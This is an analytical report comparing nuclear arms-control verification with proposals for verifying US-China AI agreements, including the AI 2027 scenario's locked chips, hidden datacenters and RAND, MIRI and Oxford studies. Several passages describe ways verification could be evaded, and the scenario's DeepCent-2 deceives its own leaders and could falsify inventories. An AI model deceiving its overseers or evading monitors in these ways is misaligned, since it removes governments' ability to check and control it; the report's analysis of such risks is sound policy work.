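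By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Under the treaty, both sides could reuse the warheads on other weapons, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The right to inspect expired in 2001, although the ban had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty prohibited, and Russia denied it. Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile by the time the United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

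### New START without inspectors

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Wikipedia's *New START*. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the two countries also exchanged data regularly, reported changes, exhibited new types of weapon and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites.

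Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a serial number that the other side had on file. Without these numbers, a country could show inspectors the same missile at two bases, or replace one missile with another and report no change. If a missile's number isn't in the records, or is recorded at a different location, the country has to explain why. The signing keys inside locked chips would serve the same purpose, but unlike missile serial numbers, they have to be secret.

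The United States and Russia stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. According to SpaceWar, Russia refused when the United States tried to restart them, and on August 9, 2022, it formally barred American inspectors, citing obstacles to its own inspections in the United States. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty because of American support for Ukraine.

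Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile's nose. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an American compliance report concluded that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Schneider (2026), of the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, thinks Russia could have used the absence of inspectors to load many more warheads and may have thousands more than most Western estimates. He mostly describes a possibility rather than giving evidence for it, and the official finding is far more modest. But without inspections, Washington has few ways to check.

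Russia offered in September 2025 to respect New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a formal extension. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026) reports that he then called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" and that his press secretary said she knew of no interim deal. A senior American official told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL (2026). The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that the United States has since proposed talks among several countries. When New START expired, no other treaty was ready to replace it or its inspections.

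### What inspectors learn besides compliance

An arms race costs both sides money they could save by agreeing to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal how to attack them. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the refusals, they argue, because a state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. A workable deal has to let inspectors see enough to expose cheating, but not so much that their side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal.

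In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while the other monitors it. In each period, an attempt succeeds with probability λ, and the rival then finds out at once. If the attempt fails, monitors detect it with probability τ. Let S be the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, G what successful arming gains compared with getting caught, and k the cost of trying. If we ignore the small discount on the next period, the first state can resist cheating when

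[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance of losing the reward multiplied by its value, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. If an attempt to arm has a 10% chance of success, monitors need to detect a third of the failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, they need to detect seven in eight. Faster weapons development therefore requires much better monitoring, so a treaty about AIs that speed up research would be harder to enforce.

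In this model, if inspections had no side effects, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspections can also help the inspecting state win a war or an arms race, which limits how much monitoring the other state can safely allow. If the deal needs more monitoring than that, the two states can't agree.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had something to hide, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

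Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no such agreement on armies and air forces, because states could quickly convert civilian factories to military production and call up reservists. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain feared they would reveal how poorly prepared it was.

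The INF Treaty shows how better-designed inspections can ease the conflict. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed monitoring a single plant with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also changed their minds. They decided that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide incompetence and waste, and that inspections would have little effect on the balance of power.

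That last detail suggests the risk of transparency depends partly on who is judging it. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes Vaynman's newer book, which argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible. The three periods in the earlier paper account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but fear of inspections didn't necessarily cause all of the arming in those periods. The documents show that governments took the danger seriously, but it's hard to say how many deals they would have made without it.

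### Whether an AI's weights are the extreme case

Inspecting an AI's weights can give away more than inspecting a missile, because an inspector who copies the weights has the AI itself and can run it, retrain it and search it for inputs that make it fail. A rival could also test the copy in thousands of simulated crises to predict what the original would do in a real one. Yet the inspector would learn very little about the AI's goals from a brief look at the weights, for the reasons described earlier. Weights are probably the worst case of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, in that an attacker can get useful information from them almost immediately, while a treaty partner would have to study them for a long time to be reassured.

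How much a side gains from a copy of the other's weights depends on which side is ahead. If China obtained Safer-4's weights, it would catch up overnight, at least in software. America already has a better AI, so it would gain less from DeepCent-2's abilities, but it would learn DeepCent-2's weaknesses. Since the stronger side would lose its lead in an exchange and the weaker side would reveal its secrets, both might refuse even if they intended to keep the treaty. China's refusal in June 2028 is therefore weak evidence of guilt, as Saddam's was for the same reason.

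The two cases also share a practical problem, which is that a convincing inspection would have to examine the system that provides security. DeepCent-2 runs security at the datacenters where the Chinese would test it, and the office that protected Saddam had also hidden his weapons.

China could let American inspectors study an AI's weights on a computer in Beijing without letting them copy anything. INF inspectors accepted similar restrictions. They couldn't take their own photographs, so their hosts took pictures with the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a print. But if the host controls the computer, the inspectors need a way to check that they are seeing the real AI.

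Joint construction avoids much of this difficulty because neither country has to keep Consensus-1's weights secret from the other. The buildings are still sensitive, since an inspector walking through a military datacenter can learn where it is vulnerable and what else runs there.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

New START counted warheads on missiles, but a treaty that required countries to dismantle individual warheads would need proof that each one was real. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes the challenge as proving this to inspectors without revealing the weapons' classified details.

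One answer is an information barrier. An instrument measures radiation from the object, and a computer inside it compares the measurement with one from a genuine warhead. The measurement stays inside the device, and the inspectors see only a yes or no, such as a green or red light.

Both sides then have to trust the box. The host would worry that a box supplied by the inspectors secretly stored the measurement, and the inspectors would worry that a box supplied by the host was rigged to show a green light for a fake warhead. Opening the box after use might settle the inspectors' doubts, but it could reveal the warhead's design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification* that information barriers make an inspection system considerably more complex and harder for either side to check.

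Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, propose a way to verify warheads without taking the secret measurement. Their method is based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). The warhead version uses template matching, comparing a test object with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine.

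When a beam of neutrons passes through an object onto an array of detectors, thick or dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of its inside, much like an X-ray. The host prevents the inspectors from seeing this picture by preloading the detectors with its negative.

For example, suppose a genuine warhead lets 1,200 neutrons reach a certain detector. The host secretly loads that detector with 3,800 counts before the test. At another point, where 2,000 neutrons get through, the host loads 3,000. If the object is genuine, every detector shows about 5,000 and the picture is blank. The inspectors already knew it should be blank, so they learn only that the objects match. But if a fake lets through 1,500 neutrons at the first point, that detector shows about 5,300. Random variation at this level is usually about 71, the square root of 5,000, so a difference of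 300 is unlikely to be chance.

The loaded counts also have to vary randomly. If the host always loaded exactly 3,800, only the count of 1,200 real neutrons would vary, typically by about 35. Inspectors who repeated the test could calculate the secret number from that smaller variation. If the loaded counts vary as a count of 3,800 real neutrons would, the total typically varies by about 71 at every point, and inspectors can't learn the secret number from it.

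A dishonest host could still load the detectors with the negative of the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two arrays, and the inspectors choose at random which to put behind the reference object and which behind the test object. If the host has prepared one array to match the fake, it has a one in two chance of ending up behind the reference object, where the image will reveal the mismatch. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The exact chance of catching such a cheat within five rounds is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

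The detectors are tubes of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics for either side to tamper with. In computer simulations, the method distinguished genuine warheads from ones with material removed. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues tested it with real neutrons and showed that the detectors could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The experiment supports the physics, but using the method on actual warheads would also mean working within military security rules and with a host that might be trying to cheat.

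This method replaces trust in a sealed computer with trust in simpler things. The inspectors need to be sure that the neutron source works, that the detectors respond properly and that nobody changes the loaded counts after the random choice. The host has to make sure that the inspectors don't add their own detector and that everything is lined up correctly, because if the two patterns don't cancel, the picture shows part of the design. If the reference object is a fake, the test only shows that the second object is the same kind of fake. The inspectors might avoid this problem by choosing the reference themselves from a missile on active duty, where a country is unlikely to keep a fake.

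Comparing two AIs is much easier than comparing two warheads. America could compare hashes every year to check that China was still running the same AI, without seeing its weights. But the choice of reference matters more for AIs, because an AI in everyday use may well have a backdoor, whereas a warhead from an active missile is very likely real. If the reference AI had a backdoor, matching hashes would only show that the backdoor was still there.

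### How the AI 2027 treaties differ

| | INF Treaty | New START | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors count** | Missiles and launchers | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Chips that run the agreed AI |
| **Who inspects** | The two rivals | The two rivals | International monitors |
| **What happens after a breach** | Talks, then whatever the other side decides | Talks, then whatever the other side decides | Locked chips fight the side responsible |
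| **How the treaty can end** | Six months' notice | Expiry after 15 years, including an extension | No stated way |

The size of the missiles helped INF inspectors more than any instrument did. They could ignore anything smaller than a missile, but someone could smuggle an AI chip out of a factory in a pocket. Inspectors at a chip factory would have to check every bag and box, or count the chips as they were made and account for each one afterward. A chip treaty might also cover millions of processors, compared with the 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, and sampling can't show where each processor is.

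INF inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them, so neither superpower relied on a neutral body to tell it whether the other was cheating. *AI 2027* calls its monitors international, which could mean teams from both countries or an independent organization. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could ease the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a country complies. But both sides would have to believe that the organization was impartial and free of spies. The CIA corrupted the monitor in Iraq, and a superintelligence might find this easier to do than the CIA did.

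The largest difference is in how a breach is handled. Verification under state treaties is meant to detect violations early enough for the other side to respond, but the treaties leave the response to that side. The INF Treaty set up a commission where the parties could discuss suspected violations, but it could act only with their agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to keep the arms-control process alive. This is a critic's view, and the American withdrawal from the treaty in 2019 is a partial counterexample, though it came after Russia had deployed the disputed missile. Such delays are tolerable when each side has enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but they would be much more dangerous if a few months of unrestricted AI research could decide which side prevails.

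*AI 2027* builds enforcement into the chips, so nobody needs the political courage to punish a violation, but nobody can decide that a violation is too small or too uncertain to fight over either. The American finding about Russia's warheads in 2024 included the words "may" and "small number". Human governments can complain about such a finding and wait. If Consensus-1 ignored evidence this weak, a government could cheat a little at a time. If Consensus-1 acted on it, it might attack a government that had done nothing wrong. The treaty would need smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or a temporary limit on computing power, but *AI 2027* doesn't mention any.

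### The right to leave

Article XV of the INF Treaty gave either party the right to withdraw if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The withdrawing party had to explain those events and give six months' notice, but it didn't need anyone's permission. Most arms-control treaties contain a similar clause. Locked chips would take that right away, because a government that announced its withdrawal would still own machines that enforced the treaty against it.

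This objection is serious even for governments that don't plan to cheat. A country may want to leave because its rival is violating the treaty in a way Consensus-1 fails to recognize, or because the treaty contains a mistake. Circumstances outside the treaty can also change. American officials rejected another treaty with Russia alone partly because of the threat from other nuclear powers. If America and China locked their chips and a third country later built a superintelligence on unlocked ones, America and China might both have good reason to leave. Leaders who foresee this may refuse to sign at all, so an exit clause can make governments willing to join, though it also weakens the treaty.

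A right to leave brings back the commitment problem. Six months' notice of leaving a missile treaty gives the other country time to prepare, because building and deploying a new force takes longer than that. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 needs about a month to build Agent-5, so a country that got its chips back might win before the notice period ended. Each side also gets something in return for giving up this right, because its rival gives it up too.

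Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how long it lasts and how good the treaty is. The parties can't foresee everything, so they may need an exit. They could let Consensus-1 end the treaty if both governments agreed. This would let them correct mistakes that both want to fix, but it wouldn't help a country whose rival benefited from a mistake.

They could also allow one side to leave if Consensus-1 unlocked both countries' chips at the same pace. The country that left would then gain no head start, and its rival would see the change coming. But this would bring back any earlier imbalance in computing power. By the earlier estimate, a side with five times its rival's computing power would again have an 83% chance of winning a war. The stronger side could threaten to leave whenever it wanted better terms, and the weaker side would have lost much of the protection it joined the treaty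 to get.

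## Undeclared datacenters and current proposals for verifying AI agreements

Inspectors can count every chip in a declared datacenter without learning whether the country has an undeclared datacenter elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, where they checked declared sites during the 1980s but did not uncover the country's secret weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War.

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared, most of it at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, and correctly reported that none was missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. It had done some of this work at undeclared sites and some at Tuwaitha, in buildings the IAEA had no reason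 to enter. A defector and American intelligence helped direct the inspectors to the equipment. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger type of agreement, which gives inspectors more information and access to places a country hasn't declared.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, adapt the IAEA's approach to datacenters. Their inspectors would have to establish four things:

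1. The country really ran the computations it reported.
2. The models, data and code it reported obey the rules.
3. Its known datacenters aren't also doing unreported work.
4. It has no hidden datacenters, whether inside a known site or elsewhere.

A cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared datacenters but find only 20% of hidden datacenters. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden datacenter and have an 80% chance of avoiding detection, however good the checks at declared sites were.

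### Whether a hidden cluster falls behind

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that both countries will hide some datacenters, but they give two reasons why the treaty could survive this. First, computing power limits AI research, so a hidden cluster with 5% of the computing power previously available could do research only about 5% as fast. Second, infrastructure already running the treaty AI would search for the cluster.

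Five percent would still be a lot of computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, which draw 2 gigawatts, so 5% would be 125,000 H100s drawing 100 megawatts. With its next datacenters, OpenBrain can train a model with 10²⁸ operations over 150 days. A cluster with 5% of that capacity could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time, 25 times the figure *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.

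Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 3 each year. The hidden 5% can do what the full 100% could do at the start once training is 20 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, this takes

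ln 20 / ln g

years, which is 2.7 years at threefold annual gains and 1.7 years at sixfold gains.

This assumes that the cluster gets the improvements as fast as researchers elsewhere used to make them, for example because companies keep publishing them or spies steal them. A cluster that has to find them by itself will take longer. How much longer depends on how strongly research depends on computing power:

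| Source of the efficiency gains | Years needed at 3x a year | Years needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers elsewhere, at full speed** | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| **The cluster alone, if research speed follows the square root of computing power** | 12 | 7.5 |
| **The cluster alone, if research speed is proportional to computing power** | 55 | 33 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume the proportional case but give no evidence for it in their appendix on verification. The assumption is plausible for ideas that researchers can test only by training a large model. Other ideas can be tested on small models first, and a single one can save years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would reduce the 2.7 years in the table to about 11 months.

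The table also assumes that research continues at today's pace. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI speeds up research 150-fold in February 2028. If a hidden cluster ran that AI, even the 55 years would shrink to about four months, unless the possible gains ran out first.

Models that anyone can download give some idea of how quickly these savings spread. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues. That is about a fifth as many as GPT-4, which came out 22 months earlier and is the weaker model. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models. If so, R1 is weaker evidence of what a developer can achieve alone, but a hidden cluster could also train on other models' outputs. Scher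 and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, they think the next competitor would likely need a couple of years.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a hidden cluster couldn't compete with the big monitored datacenters, even if those began with safer and less capable AIs. That holds only if the treaty lets the big datacenters keep improving their AIs. Yet the same appendix gives "pushing the capabilities frontier" as an example of what monitors should prevent. If they did prevent it, the cheater would have as long as it needed to catch up. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress everywhere, so they treat the absolute number of unmonitored chips as the danger, not just their share of the total.

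An undeclared cluster could be dangerous without training a new AI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, so a cluster with 5% of OpenBrain's computing power could run about 15,000. A government would only need to keep a copy of its old AI's weights, which would fit on a few disks that inspectors would be unlikely to find.

### What a treaty AI could find

The treaty AI's chances of finding the cluster depend on which systems the AI runs. If it managed the electricity grid, it would probably notice 100 megawatts going to a single unexplained building, and satellites might detect the heat. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many small datacenters with little loss of efficiency. Spread over 100 sites, the cluster would need only 1 megawatt at each,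 about as much as a large office building.

The owner could also leave the cluster switched off, so that it used no power and gave off no heat. But an idle cluster does no research, so the owner has to choose between staying hidden and keeping up with others' research. That makes Kokotajlo and colleagues' two arguments stronger together than separately. They apply much less to a government that keeps a cluster in reserve for one attack with an AI it already has.

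If every factory made only locked chips, the hidden stock would stop growing. The existing hidden chips would wear out, but perhaps not soon enough. If a fifth of them failed each year while efficiency tripled, the cluster's effective power would still grow 2.4-fold a year. It would make up the factor of 20 in 3.4 years, compared with 2.7 years if no chips failed.

People who know about a hidden cluster might report it. According to Baker and colleagues, the paper introducing GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each person in a secret project that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. For a project with ten people, the chance would be 10%. In *AI 2027*, AIs do all the research by 2028, so a hidden cluster might need only a few guards and technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AIs that do engineering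 work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government that controlled its own hidden AI could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

Even if Consensus-1 suspected a particular building, someone would have to search it. Police and soldiers normally answer to the government, which may be hiding the chips. Consensus-1 could cut the building's power if it ran the grid, but the building might have a generator. *AI 2027* doesn't say whether the treaty lets Consensus-1 search military bases, read private messages or question officials. With those powers it would find much more, but it could also spy on everyone in both countries, and the governments would have to accept more intrusion than they have ever allowed foreign inspectors.

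The side that hides chips has a head start. Each government can hide them before the first locked chip arrives, with help from a superintelligence, while Consensus-1 at first runs on only a small part of the infrastructure. DeepCent-2 already manages security at the Chinese datacenters, so it could falsify the inventory that Consensus-1 would have to start its search from.

### The four options in *AI 2027*

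In their appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss four ways to verify an agreement. The cheapest is to rely on intelligence agencies, which could use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this the most vulnerable option, because a country could train an AI on a hidden server under very tight security.

They think switching the chips off is the most reliable option, since inspectors only have to confirm that a machine isn't running. But a shutdown is extremely expensive, and it does nothing about machines the inspectors don't know about. They expect that in the long run it would favor whichever side is better at smuggling and spying.

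Alternatively, each country could register its advanced chips with the other and attach hardware that reports what the chips are doing. The scenario's fictional superintelligences plan to seal this hardware in a box with the chip, as in FlexHEG. They are confident that this could work if each side let the other help design the devices, supervise their installation and inspect them regularly, though human engineers are less confident.

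The last option is to ask officials whether they are cheating and use an AI to detect lies. Today's lie detectors work badly, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think advanced AI might improve them. They expect politicians to resist, because politicians want to be able to lie. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

A good lie detector would be especially useful against hidden datacenters, because inspectors wouldn't need to know where to look. But it would work only on people who knew about the datacenter. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 hides its real treaty from the Chinese leaders. If it also had a secret cluster, those leaders could deny that one existed without lying.

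### Proposals for real agreements

Outside the scenario, researchers have proposed ways to verify agreements made before superintelligence exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a *Summary* (2026) of one of these studies. The summary explains that governments would need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AIs can do.

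Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips there, and would first determine whether the chips were training new AIs or running existing ones. To find chips kept elsewhere, governments would combine supply-chain records, power data, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites.

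If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the 16 chips the limit allows can pass the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. If efficiency tripled each year, keeping out equally capable AIs would require lowering the limit to about 5 chips after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, though they acknowledge that such bans are usually a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

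They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will doesn't exist, and nobody has tried it. They also think states probably don't have large secret facilities yet but might build them later, which is one reason they favor acting early.

Baker and colleagues cover a wider range of rules, but mostly for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the data cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch it 98% of the time.

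This redundancy is weaker against a hidden datacenter, where nobody has installed taps or sensors. The technical layers then depend on tracking chips from the factory onward, or on locks that make a stolen chip useless. Neither covers old chips whose location is unknown. If only the three human layers worked, each with an independent 50% chance of detection, the combined chance would be 88%. It would be lower if the same secrecy defeated all three, which a competent government would try to achieve. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, which suggests that detection would rely heavily on intelligence.

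Some components of a verification system already exist. In a pilot, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used security features in current chips to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. Developers have also released a limited version of software that certifies how a model was produced. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with safer chips could cost $120 billion. They think governments could use the layers of verification that rely on people with relatively little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They doubt that any system can enforce a fixed limit on AI forever, since chips and algorithms keep improving, but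 they think verification can give societies time to prepare defenses before dangerous abilities spread.

Harack and colleagues, whose two lead authors work at the University of Oxford, rate how well countries could verify different kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | If adopted today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Pool resources for a shared AI project** | Verifiable | Verifiable |
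| **Detect and respond to emergencies in computing** | Not verifiable | Perhaps |
| **Regulate computing in datacenters** | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

Some current proposals call for simple verification devices in datacenters and a separate datacenter, checked by both sides, where inspectors' programs could analyze confidential data without revealing it. The ratings of these proposals are the authors' judgments and don't come from trials. They also depend on somebody doing the work, and the 2024 grants for FlexHEG research that Baker and colleagues list totaled only $4.1 million.

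The MIRI and Oxford estimates seem to conflict. The MIRI group thinks its agreement could work now, while the Oxford group says that countries can't yet verify rules on datacenter computing. They differ partly because they ask different things of inspectors. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose crude limits and would put inspectors next to the chips. Harack and colleagues at Oxford want to verify detailed rules, even where armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. A treaty like the one in *AI 2027* would have to cover those secret uses, so the Oxford estimate is more relevant to it.

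### Whether to prepare for a treaty with China

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing governments or companies to reveal their secrets. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that such tools would let the two countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other. Advocates want to start early because the equipment takes years to develop and test, and governments in a crisis could use only what already existed.

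Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, think a treaty would harm the United States even if such tools existed. They say Beijing "intends to cheat" and expects American courts to hold the United States to its promises. They also think China wants controls because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They recommend that the United States deny China chips and other technology and develop AI as quickly as possible.

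Their evidence of China's intentions is mostly China's record on trade agreements, along with German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. A history of cheating is a good reason to demand strict verification, but it doesn't show that verification would fail. By their own account, other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to respond. That was a failure of enforcement, the part of a treaty that *AI 2027* assigns to machines.

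Dodge and Hochberg's stronger argument is that inspectors can't tell from an inventory of equipment how an AI is being used, because the same model can write a legal brief and plan a cyberattack on the same hardware. This is a problem for rules about how people use an AI, but less so for limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The article also cites smuggling, including a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling makes undeclared chips harder to find, but it also weakens the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer. According to a note at the end, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing both arguments, and the authors edited it.

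### The American and Chinese talks

When the American and Chinese governments met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was the American national security advisor at the time of the meeting, told the newspaper that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

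After a summit in late September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on what it calls "super intelligence" and a separate channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

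Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the US-China AI dialogue on November 10, a week before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not list verification as a topic. The two governments haven't announced any limits on AI development that inspectors could verify.

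Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then require both governments to agree on which ones to share with each other.
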